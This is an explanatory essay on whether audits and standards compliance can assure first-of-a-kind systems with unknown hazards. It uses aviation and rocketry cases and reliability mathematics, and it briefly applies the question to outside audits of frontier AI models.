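# Whether Process Assurance Can Cover First-of-a-Kind Systems with Unknown Hazards

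## What is process assurance, and when is a system the first of its kind?

Process assurance is confidence in a system based on how people developed and managed it. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and power stations all use it to some degree when they check that a developer wrote down and reviewed requirements, trained its staff and kept records. Engineers contrast it with product evidence, which comes from tests, analysis or operation of the system itself.

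Process assurance is harder to interpret when the system is new. Suppose an auditor confirms that the builder of a machine unlike any before it followed every safety procedure, but the people who wrote those procedures had older machines in mind. The auditor has learned something about the builder, but it is much less clear whether the auditor has learned anything about the machine's safety. Safety engineers have disagreed about this for years.

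### Two kinds of evidence about one system

Aircraft software illustrates the difference. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, according to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). Several concern reviews of the software's high-level requirements, which must correctly represent what the wider system needs. A signed record that the team held such a review is process evidence, while a test showing that the finished program responds correctly to a faulty sensor reading is product evidence. The boundary is not always clear, since one file may contain both a test result, which is about the program, and a statement that the team ran every planned test, which is about the team.

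Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on whether software standards work, that DO-178C does not directly measure what the software contributes to system safety, or even whether the software is correct. The standard requires things an assessor can check, such as a completed review. These requirements are also aimed at making the software correct, which means that it does what its own requirements specify. A program can meet all its requirements and still help to cause an accident if those requirements were wrong.

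A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. It need not involve a broken part. *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), published in NASA's ASK Magazine, describes system safety as managing hazards rather than eliminating component failures. A hazard list is the written set of hazards that a standard is based on or that a developer or auditor works from. A standard is a published set of requirements. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, divides prescriptive rules into those about the product, such as electrical codes, and those about the process of designing it and assuring its safety. An audit checks whether an organisation's practice meets such requirements.

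A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A standard mostly specifies which evidence to produce, but whoever writes a safety case must also explain why the evidence is enough. The argument can draw on evidence about both the process and the product, and Gallina, in *A Model-driven Safety Certification Method for Process Compliance*, treats process-based and product-based arguments as its two components. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) raise the question of how to balance them in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, which concerns the equipment that protects CERN's particle collider. They ask whether the argument should be based on a technical understanding of how the design controls risk or on compliance with a standard.

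### Known, underappreciated and unknown hazards

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, distinguishes risks that analysts understand from those they underestimate and those they have never thought of. The hazards in three aviation cases fall into the same three groups.

Fire in nickel-cadmium aircraft batteries is a known hazard. Fires and failures increased as more small airplanes used these batteries, and in 1977 and 1978 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued rules for nickel-cadmium batteries on large airplanes. Auditors can now check such battery installations against those rules.

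An underappreciated hazard is one that people have identified but judge to be less likely or less severe than it is. Boeing knew that a cell in the lithium-ion battery of its 787 airliner could overheat and vent, and estimated that this would happen about once in 10 million flight hours. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports that it happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been roughly 1 in 74,000. Boeing also underestimated the severity. Its safety assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would vent only that cell and cause no fire. AINonline's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that the company gave no engineering justification for this assumption.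 In the first event, aboard an airplane parked in Boston, all eight cells overheated and the battery burned.

An unknown hazard is one that nobody responsible for the system has identified. On 17 January 2008, both engines of a Boeing 777 lost power on the approach to Heathrow, and the airplane came down about 330 metres short of the runway. Ice had built up inside the fuel system, broken loose and restricted the fuel flow at a heat exchanger on each engine, though for the left engine this is only the most likely explanation. The heat exchanger complied with the certification requirements, but these took no account of the phenomenon because the risk was "unrecognised at that time", according to *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010) by the AAIB, the British air accident investigator. An earlier AAIB bulletin, *Interim Report 2*, adds that, as far as the investigators knew, nobody had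 ever proposed the tests that exposed the weakness. The accident revealed the hazard, and the AAIB then asked American and European regulators to review their rules on the sudden release of ice.

The 2008 and 2013 cases differ for an auditor. Boeing's own analysis included the overheating battery, so a sceptical reader could have challenged the number and the missing justification, but nobody had analysed the ice hazard. Some accidents that seem to come without warning involve hazards that were already on record. Benjamin and colleagues class both Space Shuttle disasters as underappreciated hazards, because engineers already knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter.

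### How new is new?

Novelty comes in degrees, and the smallest is a new part in a familiar design. The 787 was a twin-engine jet like many others, but large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine new requirements for them because the FAA considered its existing rules inadequate. The agency had little aviation experience with such batteries, so it drew on the problems with overcharging, over-discharging and flammable components that makers of wireless telephones and electric vehicles had met. One requirement was a design that precluded "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This is roughly what later happened in Boston, so the failure did not come from a gap in the regulator's list. The FAA still handles new parts this way. Its *Special Conditions* (2026) cover non-rechargeable lithium batteries on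 the much older Boeing 757.

A familiar design can also move into a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a guidance unit practically identical to the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. On its maiden flight in June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up after about 40 seconds. Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a number that the software could not convert from one format to another. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error but protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three in range. That reasoning was wrong for one of the three on Ariane 5, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The error shut down both the main unit and its backup, though neither had a hardware fault. The calculation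 that caused it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it for commonality with the older rocket.

The largest step is a new principle of operation. The first nuclear reactor depended on a sustained chain reaction, which no earlier machine had used. For such a system, a regulator has no hazard list to borrow from a neighbouring industry, and engineers have no older version whose assumptions they could recheck. A "first-of-a-kind system" is one so unlike its predecessors that their record is little help in predicting how it will fail. A new principle of operation is the clearest case, but a new part or setting can make a piece of an otherwise ordinary system first-of-a-kind.

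Early rockets give a rough idea of how much it helps to build on an earlier design. Atlas, which Benjamin and colleagues treat as a design from scratch, had failed ten times by its 19th flight. Delta's engineers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, while Delta failed in one of its first five. The comparison is crude because Atlas was also developed in a hurried Cold War programme, and haste causes failures too.

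### What an audit can check

An auditor may check that procedures exist, that people followed them, or that they are enough to make the system safe. People often report a "passed audit" without specifying which of these the auditor checked.

An auditor reads documents to establish that procedures exist, then compares records, interviews staff and watches the work to establish that people followed them. This takes skill, but it does not require knowing how the system might hurt anyone. The auditor needs that knowledge to judge whether the procedures suffice, which means asking of each hazard whether some procedure would prevent it, catch it or limit the harm. The auditor can do this for a list of known hazards, but the conclusion applies to the system only if the list contains every hazard that matters. General protections, such as distance or spare margin, partly solve this problem because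 they can limit harm from hazards that nobody has identified.

The 787 battery shows how much these checks can differ. Boeing bought the electrical system from Thales, which bought the battery from GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer. Thales audited GS Yuasa in June 2011 and September 2012, and GS Yuasa dealt with every discrepancy the audits found. None concerned wrinkles in the cell windings or stray manufacturing debris, either of which can lead to a short circuit. The NTSB found that Thales had not realised the manufacturing process could produce such defects. GS Yuasa's scanner could not distinguish individual layers of the winding, and the company rejected fewer than 1 percent of its cells. A low rejection rate can result from excellent manufacturing or from an inspection that misses defects, and the investigators thought most of the evidence pointed to the inspection. Industry research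 from about the same period had already linked battery failures to manufacturing defects, so a better-informed auditor could have asked about them.

The Ariane 5 programme also had good records that proved inadequate. The inquiry board praised the engineering and the "completeness and traceability of documents", but named the review process as a contributory factor in the failure.

### The dispute

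Critics of process assurance point out that standards are based on experience with earlier systems, so a standard may miss the novel hazards of a new one. In a talk, *Scientific Certification*, Rushby (2007) said that standards work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, but that they contain "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". Another version of the slides summed up the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried", rather than how well the developers did. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between assurance of the process and the integrity of the software.

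The objection is stronger for a first-of-a-kind system. Two builders could follow the same procedures exactly and both pass the audit, even though one machine is safe and the other contains a lethal hazard that no procedure addresses. If both builders were equally likely to pass, then under the formal theory of evidence, passing does not help distinguish the safe machine from the hazardous one.

Defenders of process assurance can start with aviation's record. Rushby, who is not uncritical of standards, wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because he excludes incidents caused by faulty requirements. DO-178C does not cover those faults, and requirements are where one would expect a missed hazard to cause harm. Graydon and Holloway add that careful developers might both conform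 to standards and build safe systems, in which case their care, rather than the standards, would explain the record.

The defenders' better argument is that if unknown hazards discredit process evidence, they also discredit much of the product evidence that comes from testing. Testers choose tests based on what they think could go wrong. GS Yuasa tested its battery, but not under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the version it tested differed from the final design. Nobody tested the 777's heat exchanger against a sudden release of ice because nobody had thought of it. Tests of a complete system in realistic conditions might reveal surprises, but Benjamin and colleagues note that such tests of spacecraft generally cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability of failure.

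Many procedures also exist to search for hazards, not only to guard against a fixed list of them. The Ariane 5 inquiry board wrote that reviewers on a programme of that size handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". DNV (2019), a certification company, publishes a recommended practice for qualifying novel technology, with the stated aim that the failure modes under study be "relevant and complete", but a search can fail without anyone noticing.

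Both sides can accept that procedures reduce careless mistakes and control hazards that people already understand. They disagree about whether a method that engineers developed for finding hazards in familiar systems still finds them in an unfamiliar one, and whether an outsider could tell if it had not.

This question matters in practice for frontier AI developers, the companies building AI models at or near the most capable level. An unreleased model has no public track record, and outside researchers can test it only if the company gives them access. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely mostly on records of how the company trained, tested and guarded the model.

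## What can evidence about procedures show about a system's safety?

A list of the procedures a developer followed does not show how often the software will fail, although people tend to conclude that software built to a demanding standard will rarely fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, write that engineers have no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will bring the failure rate below a particular threshold. Habli and colleagues quote a similar warning from DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate.

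Strigini and Povyakalo still think process evidence has one sound use in estimating risk, which is to support the belief that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. The best formal defence of process assurance starts from this idea, which is appealing because testing can establish so little by itself.

### The limits of testing

Suppose a system has probability p of failing on any one trial. The probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make such a clean run unlikely, so a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes its probability less than 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of failure could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

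Engineers can also use the rule in reverse to calculate how much testing a target requires. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an analysis that found self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

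Aircraft software is even harder to assure through testing. The target for the most critical programs is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years. They estimate that testing before release can demonstrate failure rates of about one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 to a million times the target rate.

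A clean run is also weak evidence that a system will keep working for a long time. If p were 3/n, the chance of getting through another n trials without failure would be only about 5%. The trials may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a very long clean run can eventually reduce confidence in the system, because so many successes might mean that every trial was in effect the same. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, because a fault-free program would also explain the clean run.

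### The argument from freedom from faults

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) asks what developers gain from doing more assurance work, as they must when they meet 71 objectives at the highest level of DO-178C instead of 26 at Level D. The work consists largely of examining requirements and code, yet nobody expects it to find faults in a finished safety-critical program, and finding any would cast serious doubt on how the program was developed. The paper answers that the extra work increases confidence in a single property, the absence of faults that could cause the failure in question.

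The symbol p_nf stands for the probability that the software is nonfaulty in this sense. This probability describes what an assessor knows, since any given program either has such a fault or does not. A demand is one occasion on which the software has to work, such as a flight. If the software is faulty, it fails on a randomly selected demand with probability p_F|f. Fault-free software never fails, so the overall probability of failure on one demand is p_F|f × (1 − p_nf).

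The software can survive n independent demands in two ways. It may have no relevant fault, in which case it is certain to survive them all. Or it may have a fault and get through anyway, which happens with probability (1 − p_F|f)^n. Weighting each case by its probability gives the chance of survival:

p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)^n

Suppose the software, if faulty, would fail on one flight in 1,000. The table gives its chance of completing n flights without failure for three values of p_nf, where zero means the assessor is sure there is a fault.

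| Flights (n) | p_nf = 0 | p_nf = 0.9 | p_nf = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.937 | 0.994 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

The columns hardly differ over a single flight. By 10,000 flights, software that certainly has the fault has almost certainly failed, while the other two columns have levelled off at p_nf, where they stay however many flights follow. They level off because a design fault is either in the program from the first day or never there. More flights give an existing fault more chances to cause a failure, but they cannot create a fault.

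The floor is useful for systems with long lives. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor who relied on failure rates would have to show that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand. That takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three. An assessor who could justify a p_nf of 0.9 would have at least as much confidence without running those trials.

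The formula is simple probability and hard to fault, but a value for p_nf is much harder to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. The same organisation may have used the same process on a series of similar products that proved fault-free, or experience may show that a verification method catches a known, high percentage of faults. Both sources depend on earlier products, and Strigini and Povyakalo concede that the relevance of past experience to the current product is "never certain". A first-of-a-kind system also lacks the long track record that aviation can draw on.

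Complexity is another obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a claim of "perfection" plausible for an extremely simple component that engineers have analysed extensively. Bishop and colleagues do not think the claim is generally plausible for the control functions of self-driving vehicles, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. For such systems, they suggest the weaker claim that the chance of failure per demand is below some very small bound. Over a short period this has nearly the same effect as freedom from faults, but over a long one the lower bound on the probability of operating without failure slowly falls.

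Confidence in the safety of the most capable AI models may be impossible to quantify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of the most developed methods for measuring confidence in a safety case to frontier AI. According to the paper, the method should support useful comparative judgements even if it cannot produce an absolute probability that the main safety claim is true.

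### Extending confidence from early use to wider use

A p_nf of 0.9 means there is a 10% chance that the software is faulty, but it does not measure how often faulty software would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo think people would probably not accept a 10% chance that an aircraft has a fault that causes a catastrophe on 1% of flights. Assessors therefore also need some evidence from tests or early operation.

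They rarely know enough to say how likely each value of p_F|f is, so Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst case. Faulty software that failed on nearly every demand would have been exposed by the first few, and software that hardly ever failed would do little harm. The worst value is therefore in between, where failures are rare enough not to have occurred yet but common enough to occur later. Even in this worst case, with a p_nf of only 0.5, a year of failure-free operation by a fleet of cars gives a better than 80% chance of another failure-free year for a fleet of the same size. With a p_nf of 0.9, the chance is above 95%.

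Rushby and colleagues use this result to explain how regulators can approve a new airliner. All the aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. For a p_nf above 0.9, they find that the predicted chance of survival is well above the floor if more than n/10 failure-free demands have already been observed. A thousand test flights meet this condition only when n is less than about 10,000 flights. But a regulator initially needs enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in that time, the added experience supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet, and so on. They call this "bootstrapping" and contend that it is the first scientific explanation of how certification works in industries such as commercial aviation.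 When they wrote, they had not yet asked certifiers whether the account seemed plausible.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how far ahead such predictions can reach. A p_nf of 0.82 is needed for 95% confidence that no mishap will occur over a future period as long as the past one. For a period 100 times as long, the required p_nf is about 0.95, so nearly all the confidence must exist before operation begins. A growing fleet also uses up the predicted amount of operation sooner. If the prediction covers five times as much operation as has already occurred, a fleet of constant size takes five times as long as the past period to complete it, while a fleet that adds vehicles at a steady rate takes only about 1.45 times as long.

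These calculations apply only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, which Bishop and colleagues doubt for consumer self-driving cars, given the current pace of development. The calculations also require that no relevant failure has occurred. After one, the probability that the software is fault-free is zero and the floor disappears. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers normally take a supposedly fault-free product out of service when it fails and then look for the fault.

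Operating records must also be detailed enough to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. They found that when records show that the software failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the records conservatively.

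*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on autonomous systems, criticizes bootstrapping. It argues that "probably perfect" reasoning exposes public road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. This objection is serious because if the initial p_nf was too high, the first users and the people around them bear the risk of that error. Starting with a small release limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it doesn't make the initial estimate more accurate.

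### What "fault-free" has to cover

The floor protects people only if "fault-free" means free of every fault that could cause the failure they care about. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore define a fault as something that would make the software violate safety requirements in its actual context of use. They note that a subcontractor may prefer to call software fault-free if it satisfies the contract's written specification, even if that specification is wrong. An assessor who treats a p_nf based on the subcontractor's definition as if it were based on the safety definition will overestimate the floor.

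An example with invented figures shows how much uncertainty about unknown hazards can matter. Suppose an auditor finds excellent compliance with procedures that address every hazard on a list. If the list is complete, the probability that the system is free of dangerous faults is 0.99. But because the system is new, the probability that the list is complete is only 0.6. The overall probability that the system is free of dangerous faults is then at least 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594.

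The true probability could be higher, because a system with an incomplete hazard list may still be harmless, but the audit gives no reason to assume so. Better compliance raises only the 0.99, so even perfect compliance would raise the lower bound to at most 0.6, whereas raising the chance of a complete list to 0.7 would raise it to 0.693. Nobody has a standard way to measure that chance, and estimating how many hazards remain undiscovered is also hard.

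Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make a similar calculation for safety claims in general. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a safety argument is right and the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per demand. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because the hazard analysis left something out, they are confident only that the chance is at most one in 1,000. The upper bound on the overall chance of an accident is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the bound.

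The safety requirements for software developed under DO-178C come from a separate analysis of the whole aircraft, which engineers might carry out under another document, ARP4754A. Graydon and Holloway note that DO-178C excludes all safety analyses from its scope and does not single out safety requirements for special care. This division is partly deliberate, because it spares programmers from having to be safety experts. But even when software fully complies with DO-178C, its safety depends on the aircraft analysis.

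That dependence matters because some evidence suggests that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in carrying them out. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a car radio that turns itself up as the car speeds up, which requires a data link to the engine's control unit. An attacker might use that link to reach the brakes, even if every program involved meets its requirements. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, includes a process for assessing hazards, but it covers only failures of individual electrical and electronic items.

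McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, calls doubt about the requirements "essential" uncertainty and doubt about their implementation "accidental" uncertainty. Essential uncertainty comes from limited understanding of the physical world. His example is whether engineers know how volcanic particles in the air affect radar detection. Careful coding would not answer that question. In the invented example above, essential uncertainty keeps the chance of a complete list down at 0.6.

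### Do the standards work?

The formula requires evidence that following a standard produces software without dangerous faults. Graydon and Holloway, reporting on a 2014 workshop, found that little is known about whether software safety standards work. They also found that people do not agree on what "work" means, and they describe four possible meanings.

For a decision about deployment, the most relevant sense in which a standard can work is that using it puts a limit on the uncertainty in a claim about safety or correctness. They write that too little is known to say whether any standard works in this sense.

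A more modest meaning is that the standard makes developers less likely to commit specific mistakes, or more likely to catch them. This helps to the extent that a new system resembles older ones. For instance, a ban on most backward jumps may once have reduced errors in assembly language, but it makes no sense for most modern programming languages.

A standard might also work by raising developers' competence, either by teaching them or by keeping incompetent firms out of the market. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. Finally, a standard might work by giving certifiers leverage. A certifier who can refuse a certificate can insist on a safer design, even if the standard is vague.

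Competence and leverage seem most likely to carry over to a first-of-a-kind system, because neither requires the standard's writers to have foreseen the hazard. But leverage requires a certifier who can recognise an unsafe design, which is difficult if nobody has seen a similar design.

Aviation's good safety record does not settle whether complying with standards makes systems safe. Careful developers may explain both the compliance and the safety, and Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has measured the correlation between the two. Accidents are so rare that many applications do not provide enough operating time to count them. Standards also change, and stories about lenient assessors suggest that compliance with the same text can mean different things. McDermid considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates. Results also depend on engineers' skills, management, tools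 and resources, and he writes that no company works the way a standard describes.

Researchers can still examine the standards themselves. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, wrote out the implicit argument of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security, and reviewed it for weaknesses. They found 121 issues with relying on the standard to show that software is adequately secure, even though it had already gone through several rounds of review and revision. Some issues were vague wording, while others were failures to require evidence that would substantially increase confidence. These findings weaken the inference from a certificate to a secure product, though they do not show that evaluated products are insecure.

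McDermid suggests checking instead whether a standard's higher levels reduce uncertainty more than its lower levels do. He speculates that some standards, including one for railway software, would fail this check.

### Process evidence as support for tests

Much of this criticism comes from safety engineers at the University of York. Habli and colleagues support their claim of a "large inductive gap" by citing Felix Redmill's observation that the processes a standard assigns to each level reflect value judgements about what is enough. They also cite an earlier paper in which McDermid found that the evidence did not support the assumption that software developed using the processes for higher levels fails less often, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

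They propose that developers start with the product, asking what evidence would show that the software performs each safety function, and then choose procedures that can produce that evidence. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly had already described such a scheme in *Software Safety Arguments*. If a program must respond within a time limit, an analysis of its longest possible running time is "direct" evidence. Records showing that the engineers analysed the same version they delivered, and that they were competent to do so, are "backing" evidence.

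The critics want to keep process evidence because it includes backing evidence. Habli and colleagues argue that a test result is only as trustworthy as the testing. A reader needs to know whether the testers were independent of the designers, chose their cases systematically and ran them on the final code. For instance, test results alone would not have revealed that the 787 battery GS Yuasa tested was not the final design.

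The York researchers and the defenders of process assurance agree that a safety case needs evidence about both the product and the process, but they disagree about whether compliance with a standard can be enough by itself. Regulators also differ in the evidence they require. Bishop and colleagues report that Western civil aviation regulators accept a demonstration of high-quality practices for design faults and do not ask for statistical evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of "production excellence" and for independent measures that include statistical testing.

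A product-based argument can still miss an unknown hazard. Habli and colleagues illustrate their method with software that must not launch an air-to-air missile too early. In one diagram, they assume that engineers have correctly identified all the hazardous failures, and they add that a full version would have to argue for this assumption. Weaver and colleagues likewise require proof that the safety requirements cover every hazard to which the software can contribute. They suggest supporting this claim with the thoroughness of the hazard analysis, which is evidence about how carefully people searched for hazards.

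## Does predicting safety depend on past experience with similar designs?

Evidence that a development process produces fault-free software has to come from earlier products. Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, argues more broadly in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that regulators cannot predict a new airliner's reliability from tests and calculations, although their paperwork suggests that they do. In his view, their predictions come true because each new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for decades. If he is right, aviation's good record gives little reason to trust similar paperwork for a first-of-a-kind system. He later developed the argument in a book, *Rational Accidents* (2023).

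### The case against prediction

Every safety-critical system on a new airliner has a target of one failure per billion flight hours, which direct testing cannot demonstrate. Even a thousand units running side by side would need 114 years to reach a billion hours. By the rule of three, a billion hours without a failure would show only that the mean time to failure exceeds about 330 million hours.

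Engineers try to close this gap with redundancy, installing spare parts that can take over when others fail. Suppose tests show that a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If two such parts work in parallel and either is enough, engineers can square that figure to get a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option* that engineers can claim this ten-thousandfold improvement without further tests.

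But they can multiply the two probabilities only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that 1% of the failures of either part have a cause that disables both. The chance of both failing is then about 1 in a million, which is 100 times the calculated figure. To measure that 1%, engineers would have to test the parts together, and the same time limit applies to those tests.

In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, and the industry considered a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash, which nobody had considered, had clogged all four engines at once. The engines restarted after the airplane descended out of the ash cloud. Seven years later, an engine exploded on a DC-10 and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, another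 combination of failures the industry had deemed impossible.

Tests have a further weakness, which Downer calls the "problem of relevance". A test has to resemble real service in every way that matters, and nobody can list all of those ways. For instance, testers check whether an engine can survive a bird strike by running it at full power and firing birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

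For most products, small doubts of this kind do little harm. Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they matter more as the target gets stricter. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand the conditions that might arise that often. Each tenfold improvement requires them to understand conditions that are ten times rarer. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, one obscure mistake about how a material ages could invalidate the whole calculation.

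### Why predictions for airliners come true

Yet the predictions have usually been accurate, which is the paradox in Downer's title. Airlines fly thousands of near-identical airplanes almost continuously, so many types have flown enough hours to check the regulator's figures against the service record. Downer accepts that the record confirms the figures for most modern types.

He argues that the FAA does something simpler than its documents describe. It looks at how earlier systems performed, judges that the proposed changes will not make them worse, and assumes that the new systems will be about as reliable. An army estimates the reliability of its rifles in much the same way, by counting how often they have failed.

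Predicting a new airplane's safety from the record of older ones works only if the older ones have flown a great deal and the new one differs little from them. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to change its designs "design stability". Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, both promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers put them into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

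A long record with a stable design makes safety predictable, even if the record is bad. To make airplanes safer, the industry also had to investigate its failures and correct its designs. Downer's best-known example is the loss of two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, in the 1950s. The accidents revealed that stress was causing fractures at the corners of the airplane's rectangular windows. De Havilland's pressurization tests had missed the problem because they did not accurately represent some important conditions. Airliners have had oval windows ever since. The lesson is very specific, and it has stayed useful because later airliners kept the same basic design.

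Even a mature design can contain a hazard like this. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, with straps around each panel to redirect cracks, so that a rupture would make one panel flap open and release the cabin pressure safely. The design also tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. They believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. But salt water had seeped between the layers of the skin, corroding them and putting stress on the rivets, and the structure failed all at once.

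Downer calls such events "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents caused by beliefs that were well founded but wrong. He expects more of them in highly innovative systems, where engineers have had less opportunity to discover their mistakes.

### What Concorde's one crash can prove

Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that broke with the standard design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of any airliner flying today. That speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude, which created pressurization problems. The 14 Concordes that entered service made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

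One crash is too little data for such a precise conclusion. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, one crash in 50,000 flights gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million flights. The result also depends heavily on when it is calculated. The day before the crash, the same method would have given Concorde a perfect record.

The crash is still some evidence against Concorde. Downer cites an estimate that a traveller would have to take one random airline flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. If Concorde's fatal crashes had been that rare, the chance of seeing one in 50,000 flights would have been only about 0.5%. At a less demanding benchmark of one fatal crash per million flights, the chance rises to about 5%. So Concorde was probably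 less safe than the safest airliners, but nobody can say by how much.

It is also unclear whether novelty caused the accident. Downer notes that Concorde housed its engines in shared casings and that this contributed to the accident. Regulations expressly forbid that arrangement on other airliners, which suggests that regulators already knew it was dangerous. If so, this part of the accident involved a known hazard that they had accepted, rather than one hidden by the new design. Concorde's Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, crashed twice and made only 55 passenger flights, but two supersonic types are a very small sample.

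### A new battery in a familiar airplane

The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries are a better test because Boeing wrote down a predicted failure rate, and investigators later examined where it came from.

The FAA regulated these batteries through special conditions, which it writes when existing regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature. They are meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would make a conventional one. FAA engineers first describe the gap in an issue paper, and the manufacturer helps develop the new rules. Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, and the agency published the final conditions three years later. The 787 also needed special conditions on 13 other subjects, according to the NTSB.

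Using its procedure, the FAA identified the main hazard early. In a 2006 issue paper, it warned that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that cause thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. The mistakes came later, when Boeing and its suppliers estimated how often cells would fail and how far the damage would spread.

The two events of January 2013 occurred at more than 380 times the rate Boeing had predicted, which was one per 10 million flight hours. A third followed at Tokyo's Narita airport a year later. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) counts three events in under 250,000 flight hours, still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

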